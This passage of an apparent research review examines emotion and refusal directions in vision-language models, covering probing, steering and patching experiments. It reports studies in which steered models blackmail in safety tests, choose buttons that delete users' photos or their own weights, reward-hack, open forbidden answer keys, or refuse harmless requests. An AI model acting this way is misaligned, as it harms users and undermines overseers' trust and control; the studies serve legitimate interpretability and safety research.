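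One way to decide whether a voice should change a model's response is to ask what the model should do if the user stated the same fact in writing. A model should be more careful with a question about wiring if the user writes "I'm nine years old", so it should also be more careful when the voice sounds like a child's, though it should be less sure of the age. Tam and Chen checked 200 recordings of adults and found that in 18 per cent of them, the age listeners perceived conflicted with the age the speaker had reported. A model shouldn't suggest cooking instead of hiking because a user writes that she is a woman, so it shouldn't do so because of the pitch of her voice either.

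## Do emotional pictures activate emotion representations inside the model?

Most of the experiments so far compare a model's answers to different inputs, so they give little information about what happens inside the model. If a gloomy picture makes a model gamble less, the model may have represented gloom and acted on it, or it may have responded to something else in the picture. Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for the emotion directly, usually by looking for an emotion vector, a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one emotion.

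### How to compute an emotion vector

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed such vectors from stories at Anthropic, using the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, extended the method to pictures. It has four steps:

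1. Run many inputs that express each emotion through the model and average the activations at one layer. This gives an average μₑ for each emotion e.
2. Subtract the mean of these averages, which leaves dₑ, the part that distinguishes one emotion from the others.
3. Run neutral inputs through the model, find the directions in which their activations vary most, and remove those directions from dₑ. Neutral inputs express no emotion, so this variation must come from something else.
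4. Rescale the result to a length of 1.

If the columns of a matrix U hold the neutral directions, the emotion vector is

vₑ = (dₑ − dₑUUᵀ) / ‖dₑ − dₑUUᵀ‖

Both teams removed enough neutral directions to account for half of the variation among neutral inputs.

As an invented example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, and neutral pictures differ only in the first, which depends on brightness. The mean of the three averages in the table is (4, 2).

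| Emotion | Average activation | After subtracting the mean | After removing brightness | Rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | (6, 5) | (2, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| Sadness | (5, 3) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Happiness | (1, −2) | (−3, −4) | (0, −4) | (0, −1) |

Fear and sadness end up with the same vector because only one dimension is left. The three main models that Xing and colleagues studied have 4,096 dimensions, so the two emotions' vectors can differ in many ways.

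The vectors can then classify a new picture. If its activation is (3, 6), subtracting the mean gives (−1, 4). The dot product of this result is 4 with the fear vector and −4 with the happiness vector, so the picture is on the side of fear and sadness.

### Does the model use what a probe can find?

Xing and colleagues used the six vectors from Qwen3-VL-8B as a probe, meaning a calculation that reads information from activations. They tested it on photographs of faces that they hadn't used to make the vectors. The probe identified the right emotion for 51 per cent of the faces, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing. When asked directly, the model was right for 48 per cent. Emotional faces therefore activate distinguishable representations.

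But a probe can find information that has no influence on the answer. In the speech experiments, for example, Koduru and colleagues' classifier could identify speaking styles that the models mostly failed to name. To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to alter that representation and see whether the answer changes.

One way is steering, which adds the vector to the activation h at chosen positions:

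h → h + s·ρ·vₑ

Here ρ is the average length of the activations at that layer and s is the strength. Xing and colleagues mostly used s = 0.5, which adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. Steering shows that a direction can affect the answer, but not that it normally does, because the added vector may be larger than any change a real picture would produce.

The other way is to remove the direction and see whether the model gets worse. Xing and colleagues removed the part of the visual tokens that lay along the differences between the six vectors. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on faces it could normally classify fell from 98.6 to 78.1 per cent. When they removed the same number of random directions instead, accuracy was 99.0 per cent. The model therefore relies on these directions to recognise emotions, but it must also use other information, since guessing among the seven possible answers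 would give only about 14 per cent.

### What the vectors do in a text-only study

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate". They then averaged Claude's activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol, feeling great and wanting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased the activation of the "terrified" vector in the later layers, although almost every word stayed the same.

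To test whether the vectors affect preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

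They then steered the model with emotion vectors on the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised these activities' Elo scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, this means the model would choose a previously evenly matched activity 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tried, those that correlated more strongly with preference also tended to have larger effects when added (r = 0.85).

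It is less clear what the steering changed. It was applied only to the words describing an activity, so it may have altered what the activity seemed to involve as well as how much the model favoured it. For example, a model might avoid an activity steered towards "hostile" because the activity now seems to involve hostile people.

Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the vectors influence how often the model is sycophantic, uses blackmail in safety tests, and exploits flaws in how a task is scored (reward hacking). They call such patterns "functional emotions", meaning that the model behaves as a person influenced by an emotion might, and that internal representations of the emotion help cause the behaviour. They stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything, and that the mechanism may be very different from human emotion.

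Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting pattern of activity that would amount to a mood of the assistant. The emotion vectors mostly follow the emotion that matters for the current phrase or the next one, though the model can still use an emotion from earlier in the conversation through attention. If a gloomy picture affects a decision several turns later, the model may therefore be drawing on the picture again, or on words it wrote about the picture, without having been in a gloomy state in the meantime.

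### The same emotion in stories and pictures

In Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B, Xing and colleagues computed separate vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from seven sources. Three of the sources were sets of stories written by different language models. The other four were two collections of real faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), a set of generated portraits, and a set of generated scenes with an emotional atmosphere.

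The cosine measures how closely two vectors for the same emotion align, and is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The table gives the range of average cosines within each model.

| Sources compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Two sets of stories | 0.60 to 0.71 |
| Two sets of pictures | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Stories and pictures | 0.15 to 0.31 |

The cosines between story and picture vectors are low but not negligible, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. The difference between text and images does not explain the whole gap. In Ministral-3, vectors from real faces and from generated scenes have a cosine of only 0.30, although both come from pictures.

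Despite the low cosines, vectors from stories affect how a model interprets faces about as strongly as vectors from faces do. Xing and colleagues showed each model photographs from AffectNet, asked how the person felt, and added a vector at the visual tokens. The table shows the average change in log-probability for the added emotion, then for the other five.

| Model | Cosine between the vectors | Vector from faces | Vector from stories |
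|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.25 | +4.96, −1.43 | +4.77, −1.09 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.24 | +2.19, −0.52 | +1.88, −0.36 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.20 | +1.29, −0.19 | +1.20, −0.23 |

Random vectors of the same length changed these figures by at most about 0.2.

A rise of 4.96 multiplies a probability by about 140, but the model had classified these faces correctly beforehand, so the probabilities of most of the wrong emotions were probably close to zero to begin with. The number of changed answers is easier to interpret. On RAF-DB, adding Qwen3-VL-8B's vectors changed the emotion the model named for 47 per cent of faces and the gender for 2 per cent. In a larger test on AffectNet, adding the disgust vector made the model answer "disgusted" for only 32 of 3,500 faces (0.9 per cent), while the other five vectors produced their intended emotions for 14 to 60 per cent.

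### How can different directions have the same effect?

A cosine compares one pair of vectors at a time, so it does not show whether the six emotions are arranged the same way in both sets. If one of two identical maps of six towns is rotated, the arrow from the centre to each town changes direction, but the distances between the towns stay the same. Turning that map until five towns line up with the other map should line up the sixth too.

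Xing and colleagues computed the rotation or reflection that best matched five of the six story emotion vectors to the corresponding picture vectors. They then applied it to the sixth story vector and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the sixth picture vector. They repeated this with each emotion left out in turn. To see what would happen by chance, they shuffled the emotion labels of one set of vectors 500 times and reran the whole procedure each time.

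For AffectNet and the two generated sets, the average cosine for the left-out emotion was between 0.29 and 0.53, and all 27 comparisons were clearly above the shuffled results. Leaving an emotion out matters because when Xing and colleagues fitted all six pairs at once, the cosine was 0.89 to 0.98 with the picture vectors but still reached 0.86 with random ones.

RAF-DB gave weaker results, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.21, and only four of its nine comparisons passed. In its vectors, disgust is near happiness and fear is near anger, whereas in the other sources disgust is more often near anger and fear near surprise. A "fear" vector derived from a single collection of pictures may therefore reflect something particular to that collection.

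The test shows that stories and pictures give the emotions a similar arrangement, but that alone cannot explain the steering results, because Xing and colleagues added the story vectors without rotating them. The two kinds of vector must also share something that affects the answer directly. Suppose the vectors are

story: (0.5, 0.87, 0)

picture: (0.5, 0, 0.87)

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.25. If the first number affects whether the model says "afraid" and the large second and third numbers don't, adding either vector has the same effect on whether it says "afraid".

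Another experiment by Xing and colleagues supports this explanation. They aligned the three models, averaged each emotion's vectors across all models and sources, and took the space that these averages span, which has at most five dimensions. They then split each of Qwen3-VL-8B's original vectors into the parts inside and outside this shared space. The part inside raised the added emotion slightly more than the whole vector did, and the part outside had very little effect.

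The vectors of two different models can be even less similar. Those of Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL have a cosine of about zero, and adding Ministral-3's vectors to Qwen3-VL has no selective effect. Xing and colleagues ran 3,000 ordinary photographs through both models and computed the rotation that best aligned the two models' activations. After this rotation, Ministral-3's vectors raised the added emotion in Qwen3-VL by 3.33, about two-thirds as much as Qwen3-VL's own vectors did.

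### From the picture to the words

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, traced how the emotion in a picture reaches the text that Qwen3-VL-4B writes. They used pairs of pictures that differed mainly in emotion, made by having an image editor remove every sign of emotion from the original while keeping the subject, pose and background. The edited version is close to the matched neutral picture that a test of mood needs.

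The model received a happy, sad or neutral picture with a neutral sentence and had to continue the story. When the sentence was "I found a piece of paper in my pocket", the model wrote about relief and gratitude with the happy picture and about loneliness with the sad one. With the neutral picture, the continuation stayed ambiguous.

The researchers then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. They ran the model with the neutral picture, replaced the activations at some positions with those from the emotional picture, and measured how much more often the story expressed the target emotion. The table shows where patching worked best in each part of the network.

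| Layers | Position where patching worked best | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | Visual tokens | 15.0 |
| 8 to 18 | Words of the request | 16.2 |
| 19 to 35 | Last position before the reply | 17.3 |

Information about the emotion therefore seems to move from the picture to the words of the request, and then to the position where the model begins its reply. This agrees with Huynh and colleagues' finding that, in the middle layers, the words of a question take up information from irrelevant images.

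Each layer of the model contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. In the middle layers, the heads that mattered for each emotion were largely specific to it, though sadness, anger and fear shared some. In the last layers, mostly the same heads mattered for all four emotions tested.

These results show that a picture's emotion can influence text about something else, but the conditions strongly favoured this. The prompt told the model to imagine being a real person and to continue the text "with emotion", and the picture was the only source of a particular emotion. The researchers also kept only pictures whose emotion the model recognised with high confidence. A model choosing between a stock and a bond isn't prompted to use the picture's mood, so the same path might carry much less emotion or have no effect on the choice.

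### Whose emotion is it?

A model may need to represent fear to describe a frightened face, but this need not make its own decisions more cautious. An active fear vector could mean that someone in the picture is afraid, that the situation is dangerous, or that the model is about to write something fearful.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that where the activity occurs in the text helps to distinguish these. They used eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one a suitable reply would express, such as one from a user who said that AI makes them nervous. They measured the emotion vectors at the end of each message and at the colon just before the reply, and the two sets of measurements were almost unrelated (r = 0.11). Activity at the colon predicted the reply's emotional content better (r = 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). The "loving"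 vector rose at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user felt.

Even on the user's own words, the activity does not always match the user's emotion, as in the Tylenol example, where the user claimed to feel great.

Xing and colleagues steered at the visual tokens, so the steering may have changed only how the model saw the person in the photograph. They checked this by asking Qwen3-VL-8B how three different subjects felt. The table shows the average rise in the log-probability of the added emotion.

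| Subject of the question | RAF-DB | AffectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the photograph | 2.63 | 2.37 |
| The assistant | 1.78 | 1.61 |
| A third party not in the photograph | 1.91 | 1.63 |

The effect was largest for the person in the photograph, but about two-thirds of it also appeared when the question was about the assistant. The effect was at least as large for the absent third party as for the assistant, even though the picture gave no information about that person's feelings. It is therefore more likely that the added emotion spills over into any answer about feelings than that the model had taken on the emotion. Marks and Vollberg's results suggest that even a real change in how the model describes itself might not affect its choices.

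Steering also changed a judgement that did not mention emotion. Xing and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B choose between "safe" and "dangerous" and measured the change in log P(safe) − log P(dangerous). A negative change means a shift toward "dangerous".

| Added emotion | RAF-DB | AffectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | −2.60 | −1.42 |
| Fear | −1.98 | −1.13 |
| Disgust | +0.18 | −0.31 |
| Sadness | +0.52 | −0.30 |
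| Happiness | +0.77 | +0.59 |
| Surprise | +0.83 | +0.51 |

If the two answers had been equally likely, adding fear would have reduced the probability of "safe" from 50 to 12 per cent on RAF-DB and to 24 per cent on AffectNet. Disgust and sadness had small effects that differed in direction between the two collections, so the unpleasantness of an emotion does not alone explain the shift.

These judgements could come from the model becoming more cautious, or only from a changed view of the face. The second explanation is plausible because an angry person may be a threat and a frightened person may have seen one. It also fits slightly better with anger having a larger effect than fear. These judgements don't show whether the same push would change what a model decides to do about a hazard.

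To find out whether an unrelated picture changes a model's own functional state, an experimenter would have to measure the emotion vectors where the model makes its decision. In a version of Zheng's investment game with an open model, this would be the last position before the model answers "stock" or "bond". The pictures could include frightened people in harmless places and calm people in dangerous ones, to help separate a person's fear from the danger of the scene. If frightening pictures activated the fear vector at that position and made the model choose the bond more often, the experimenter could remove the vector there and repeat the trials. If the model then chose as it did with neutral pictures, that would be good evidence that the represented fear had caused the change. If it still chose the bond more often, it might have recognised the fear in the picture but chosen the bond for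 some other reason.

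## Does pushing an emotion direction change a model's decisions?

When Xing and colleagues added a fear vector while a model processed a face, the model became more likely to answer "dangerous". This may only be because the vector made the face seem frightened or threatening. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) used earthquake-damaged buildings, which have no expression to misread. Zhou took a fear direction from photographs of emotional scenes and added it while Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged whether the buildings were safe. The model then marked far more buildings as unsafe, including some that were safe.

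### A fear direction from scenes without damaged buildings

The photographs came from FindingEmo, a collection of scenes that people had labelled by emotion. A direction computed from pictures of rubble would produce more "unsafe" verdicts because it reflected physical damage rather than emotion. To avoid this, Zhou removed photographs whose labels mentioned disasters, war or building sites, and those that a separate image model classified as showing them. This excluded 45 per cent of the fearful photographs and 7 per cent of the happy ones.

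The fear direction is the average activation for 211 fearful photographs minus the average for 211 neutral ones. Zhou fixed the direction and its strength before testing any buildings. The strength was half of this difference, or about 7 per cent of the length of a typical activation. Xing and colleagues mostly used 50 per cent.

The total push may still be larger than a frightening scene would produce. Zhou measured the difference only at the end of the prompt, but added the direction in three successive layers, both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated its response. The published figures for the effect on emotion recognition are also inconsistent. Steering raised the share of photographs that the model labelled as fearful by 7.5 percentage points in the set used to choose the steering strength, but by 46 points in the final test set.

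The model judges a building in two stages. In the perception stage, it looks at photographs of the building and writes a structured description of the damage. In the reasoning stage, it receives this description, three similar past cases and the relevant inspection rules, then chooses green (inspected), yellow (restricted use) or red (unsafe). Of the 65 test buildings, 17 were green, 11 yellow and 37 red.

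### Separating evidence from the readiness to raise an alarm

Accuracy is a poor measure here. Without steering, the model classified about 40 per cent of the buildings correctly, but marking every building red would have been correct for about 57 per cent. Signal detection theory avoids this problem by separately measuring discrimination, which is how well an observer tells dangerous cases from the rest, and the decision criterion, which is the kind of threshold discussed earlier for refusals.

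The theory assumes that every building gives the observer some amount of evidence of danger. The amounts follow a normal distribution among unsafe buildings and another among the rest, with the same spread but a lower average. The observer answers "red" whenever the evidence exceeds the criterion. If H is the share of unsafe buildings marked red (the hit rate, or recall) and F is the share of other buildings marked red (the false-alarm rate), then

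d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and is 0 if the observer can't tell the groups apart. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between the averages. It is positive if the observer needs a lot of evidence to raise the alarm and negative if it needs little.

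An imaginary inspector who flags 84 per cent of unsafe buildings and 16 per cent of safe ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A colleague who flags 50 per cent of unsafe buildings and 2.3 per cent of safe ones also has a d′ of 2, but a c of 1. They distinguish unsafe buildings from safe ones equally well and differ only in that the colleague requires more evidence before flagging a building.

Without steering, the model flagged 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings and none of the other 28. A false-alarm rate of zero would make Φ⁻¹(F) infinite, so Zhou adds half a case to each count and one case to each total:

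H = (10 + 0.5) / (37 + 1) = 0.276, so Φ⁻¹(H) = −0.594

F = (0 + 0.5) / (28 + 1) = 0.017, so Φ⁻¹(F) = −2.114

d′ = −0.594 + 2.114 = 1.52

c = −½ (−0.594 − 2.114) = 1.35

By these measures, the model could distinguish the buildings moderately well but called one unsafe only when the evidence was very strong.

### What adding fear changed

With the fear direction added, recall rose from 27.0 to 75.7 per cent, or 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings. The 95 per cent interval for the increase runs from 31 to 67 points. The model marked 38 buildings red in total, so 10 of the 28 others must have been false alarms. With the same correction, these counts give

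H = 28.5 / 38 = 0.750 and F = 10.5 / 29 = 0.362

d′ = 0.674 + 0.353 = 1.03

c = −½ (0.674 − 0.353) = −0.16

These match the published values of 1.028 and −0.161, but only with the correction, so Zhou must have applied it here too, even though neither rate is 0 or 1. The criterion fell by 1.515 and discrimination by 0.493. The table gives the same calculation for the other main conditions, using counts derived from the published recall and number of red verdicts.

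| Direction | Unsafe buildings flagged (of 37) | False alarms (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random, same length | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The fall in the criterion is large, but the fall in discrimination (d′) is uncertain. If the unsteered model had made a single false alarm, its d′ would have been 1.03, the same as with fear added, but the criterion would still have fallen by about 1.27. The random direction lowered d′ more than fear did, although it produced only two more hits and two more false alarms.

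After fear was subtracted, the model never answered "red". Any model that does this gets a d′ of −0.11 on these 65 buildings, however well it can see damage, because the correction and the group sizes alone determine the value. Zhou describes this as a substantial loss of discrimination, but the result shows only that the model stopped calling buildings unsafe. It is still useful evidence, because adding and subtracting the direction moved the verdicts in opposite ways.

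The random direction's two extra hits could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46), as could the single extra hit from a happiness direction (p = 0.84). Zhou tried only one random direction at this strength, but five others at twice the strength raised recall by at most 11 points, compared with 62 for fear.

These controls do not show that fear itself is responsible. A sadness direction would have tested whether any unpleasant emotion has the same effect, but at every positive strength it made the model label nearly all photographs as sad, so Zhou could not use it. The fearful photographs probably also show more threatening situations than the neutral ones. Removing disasters doesn't remove danger in general, and a direction that represents danger would make a building seem less safe without involving any emotion.

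### Where in the process the change occurs

Adding fear only during the perception stage produced 17 of the 18 extra hits. When Zhou kept the written description, past cases and rules fixed and added fear only during the reasoning stage, the model flagged one more unsafe building. Steering therefore had little effect on how the model judged a given description. In Zheng's investment game, by contrast, pictures changed the models' choices much more than their stated probabilities.

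The average severity rating rose when Zhou added fear. It rose almost as much when Zhou subtracted fear, even though the model then called no building unsafe. Steering also changed details unrelated to danger. With fear added, the type of construction matched the original description for only 27 of the 65 buildings.

The measured shift in criterion therefore describes the verdicts but doesn't establish how the model reached them. As with the blank canvas and refusals, a lower criterion is only one possible explanation, because H and F would change in the same way if every building seemed more dangerous by the same amount.

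Zhou also lowered the threshold directly by marking as red the 38 buildings that the unsteered model rated most likely to be unsafe. This gave a d′ of 0.53, about half the value with steering. Under the theory's assumptions, moving the threshold would have left d′ at 1.52, so the unsteered model's evidence does not fit them well. The figures imply 25 hits and 13 false alarms with the adjusted threshold, compared with 28 and 10 with steering. A difference of three buildings in each count is too small to support Zhou's conclusion that steering is a better way to change the criterion than adjusting the threshold.

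Zhou also argues that poor perception did not cause the model's caution. However, when the model was given the correct published descriptions, it flagged 23 of the 37 unsafe buildings and still made no false alarms. Poor descriptions therefore seem to explain much of its low recall, and better ones would avoid the false alarms that steering introduced.

### Recognising fear and acting on it

Zhou also looked for individual neurons involved in recognising fear. A neuron is one of the 18,944 numbers that each layer computes before adding its result to the residual stream. Silencing 256 selected neurons lowered the model's accuracy on fearful photographs by 13 percentage points and hardly changed its recognition of the other emotions. Silencing 256 random neurons had almost no effect.

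With the buildings, silencing these neurons led to one extra hit, and so did doubling their activity. So the neurons the model needs to recognise fear don't seem to be responsible for the effect on its safety verdicts. The comparison is imperfect, because only 51 of the 256 neurons are in the three layers where Zhou added the fear direction. Still, it suggests that what helps a model name an emotion doesn't necessarily drive its decisions.

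These results come from one model, one collection of emotional photographs and 65 buildings. The system is a weaker reconstruction of an earlier one, whose developers had fine-tuned it and reported 66 per cent accuracy. Zhou also never placed a frightening photograph beside a building, which is the most important limitation for judging the effect of pictures. Instead, Zhou derived the direction from the emotional photographs and added it by hand.

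### Effects that natural inputs do not reproduce

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) surveyed ten sets of results, including their own, on states in language models that resemble good or bad welfare. They conclude that natural states are weaker than steered ones. Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, raised the rate of blackmail in a safety test from 22 to 72 per cent by adding a desperation vector. The natural effects in the survey include worse performance after repeated rejection and a tendency to keep pleasant conversations going.

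The survey compares different behaviours in different models, so it can't show how much weaker the natural states are. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, provide a closer comparison, though only with text. They computed a "pain" direction by contrasting sentences about painful situations, including grief, humiliation and repeated failure, with control sentences about fear, other unpleasant emotions and neutral events. They added this direction while Qwen2.5-32B chose between two buttons. They had fine-tuned the model to stop it avoiding the task by saying it has no feelings. The table shows the percentage of times it chose the harmful button.

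| Harmful button | Other button | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos | Does nothing | 0 | 13 | 3 | 59 | 75 |
| Delete the user's photos | Turns on a lamp | 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 83 |
| Delete the user's photos | Deletes the user's spam | 0 | 19 | 16 | 61 | 94 |
| Delete the model's own weights | Turns on a lamp | 1 | 15 | 15 | 36 | 88 |

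Tagliabue and colleagues also tested the model without steering, in 140 conversations where the user insulted, dismissed or manipulated it. Such conversations activate the pain direction, but in 560 choices the model never pressed the button that deletes the user's photos. If each conversation counts as one observation, the true rate of pressing it is unlikely to be above about 2 per cent, compared with 75 per cent under steering.

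The natural activation may still have an effect. Deleting someone's photographs is extreme, and the model never chose it without steering, so a small increase in its willingness to do harm might not be visible. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that a milder option, which the model already chose occasionally, would be a more sensitive test.

The strength of the steering could also explain the difference. At half the strength, most of the model's choices stayed close to those without steering, so insults might well have no visible effect if they activate the direction less than half as strongly as the injection did. At one and a half times the strength, the choices depended on which button came first. A large effect at one strength therefore can't be scaled down to predict what a weaker, natural activation would do.

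Even at the chosen strength, it is unclear whether the steered model's choices reflected a preference for harm. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the model named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52 per cent of prompts. Its accuracy on factual questions was unchanged, so it was not generally impaired, but its answers did not show a consistent preference.

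The number of random directions matters too. When the harmful button also promised to relieve the model's pain, 22 of 100 random directions led to at least as many harmful choices as the pain direction. Against the lamp or the spam folder, at most 5 of the 100 matched it. Testing only one random direction, as Zhou did at the main strength, can miss this variation.

### Effects that steering does not reproduce

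A probe can also predict misbehaviour even when adding its direction doesn't increase it. In their own experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers seven times and then gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent after seven neutral replies. Misbehaviour was more likely when probes for frustration and desperation gave higher readings. But adding the desperation direction lowered misbehaviour by 4 percentage points, about as much as adding a random direction did.

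Jhaveri and colleagues note that their steering was weak, so desperation may still have played a part. But seven rejections are also evidence that a model's methods aren't working. The model could open the answer key for that reason, while its frustration rose without affecting the choice.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar failure in decisions about risk. The direction distinguishes final gains and losses from those that exist only on paper. Researchers could read it from a Gemma model's activations, but adding it and subtracting it both raised the average bet slightly, and neither changed the median. If the direction controlled risk-taking, adding and subtracting it should have moved bets in opposite ways, as the fear direction did with Zhou's verdicts.

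Steering still shows that a model's choices can depend on valence that appears nowhere in the text. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) added a pleasant or unpleasant direction only while text-only models processed earlier text. The direction remained in the stored activations that the models used later. The visible words were identical in every condition, yet later choices shifted in proportion to the direction's strength. In Zheng's experiment, some of a picture's effect could have come through stored activations as well as the model's written recollections, though a photograph might leave a much weaker trace than an added direction.

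### Matching the push to the picture

Steering would be more informative about pictures if the experimenter matched its strength to what a picture does. Let h₁ be the activation just before the answer when a frightening photograph is attached, h₀ the activation with a matched neutral photograph, and v the emotion direction, scaled to length 1. The picture's push along the direction is

Δ = (h₁ − h₀) · v

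The experimenter would then attach the neutral photograph and add Δ·v at the same position. If the frightening photograph raised "unsafe" verdicts by 8 points and adding Δ·v raised them by 7 (invented figures), the addition would be enough to produce most of the effect. If adding Δ·v didn't change the verdicts, the frightening photograph must have worked mainly in some other way, perhaps through the information it contained or through earlier positions.

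Where the fear is added matters as much as how strongly it is added. Zhou added fear while the model was processing the building, which may be more like making the building look threatening than like showing an unrelated frightening scene. In people, this would be fear about the thing being judged rather than incidental fear. With a separate photograph, the model could attribute the fear to that photograph and leave it out of its description of the building. Zhou's results make it plausible that a frightening photograph could change a safety verdict if the fear affected that description, but they give no evidence about how often this happens.

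## Is a disturbing picture handled like harmful text?

A photograph of a car crash is unpleasant but harmless. A written request for help poisoning someone is harmful, and most models refuse it. If a model represents the two similarly, a disturbing picture could make it refuse a harmless request that accompanies the picture. Researchers can look for this with a refusal direction, which they compute in much the same way as an emotion vector.

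### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open text models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and averaged the activations for each group. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

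The researchers computed this vector at every layer, for each position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They then kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

The projection of a new activation h onto this direction is the dot product h · r̂, where r̂ is r divided by its length. It measures how far h lies along the direction.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, −1) for harmless ones (invented figures). Then r is (4, 3), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.8, 0.6). The projection is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 for the harmful average and 0.2 for the harmless one. An activation of (2, 4) has a projection of 4.0, which is closer to the harmful average.

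Suppose attaching a picture changes this activation by (3, −4). This change is as large as the distance between the two averages, but the projection stays at 4.0 because 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. A picture can therefore change a model's activations a lot without moving them toward or away from refusal.

When Arditi and colleagues added the direction r to the models' activations, the models refused harmless instructions. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. Other tests showed that the models relied on r when they refused harmful requests.

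Treating refusal as a single direction is probably a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Steering along any of the directions nevertheless produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The distinction between kinds of refusal matters for pictures because a model might decline to answer when it can't make sense of a blank image, without treating the request as dangerous.

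### Harmful, or likely to be refused?

The two sets of instructions differ both in whether they are harmful and in whether the model refuses them, so r could represent either. *Minionese* (2026) describes how Jiachen Zhao and others separated the two in 2025. They took a harmfulness direction from activations at the instruction and a refusal direction from activations just after it. They found that the two directions had separate effects, and that a model could still represent a request as harmful when it did not refuse it.

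This suggests a way to find out why a blank canvas makes some models refuse harmless but sensitive requests more often. If the canvas lowers the threshold for refusing, it should move activations along the refusal direction but not the harmfulness direction. If it makes the requests seem more dangerous, it should move them along both. Zhang and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

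### Directions from text, applied to pictures

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a refusal direction computed from text also works when the harm is in a picture. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless written instructions and kept only the harmful ones the model refused and the harmless ones it answered. They then asked the models to caption safe and unsafe pictures from a collection of about 5,000 pairs.

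Without any steering, five recent models refused to describe between 0.2 and 23 per cent of the unsafe pictures. The text models that Arditi and colleagues tested refused nearly all harmful requests, so by this measure models handle unsafe pictures and harmful text very differently. But describing a violent picture usually does less harm than helping with a violent plan, so a lower refusal rate for pictures could be justified.

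D'Incà and colleagues first strengthened whatever part of the activation already lay along the refusal direction:

h → h + α(h · r̂)r̂

Here α sets the strength of the change. In the three models used for this test, the change made the model refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones at most layers, so the text direction carries some information about pictures. But it also caused many mistakes. At one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96 per cent of the safe pictures. This happened because activations for pictures had a high projection onto the refusal direction whether or not the picture was safe.

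To correct this, D'Incà and colleagues subtracted the average activation for 128 plain images in random colours. This removes much of what all pictures have in common, so what remains mostly reflects the content of the particular picture. After the subtraction, unsafe pictures lay closer to refused text and safe pictures closer to answered text. The final method steers at one layer, and only if the remaining projection is positive. They selected the layer without using any harmful pictures. The table shows the percentage of pictures refused before and after steering.

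| Model | Safe pictures | Unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 |

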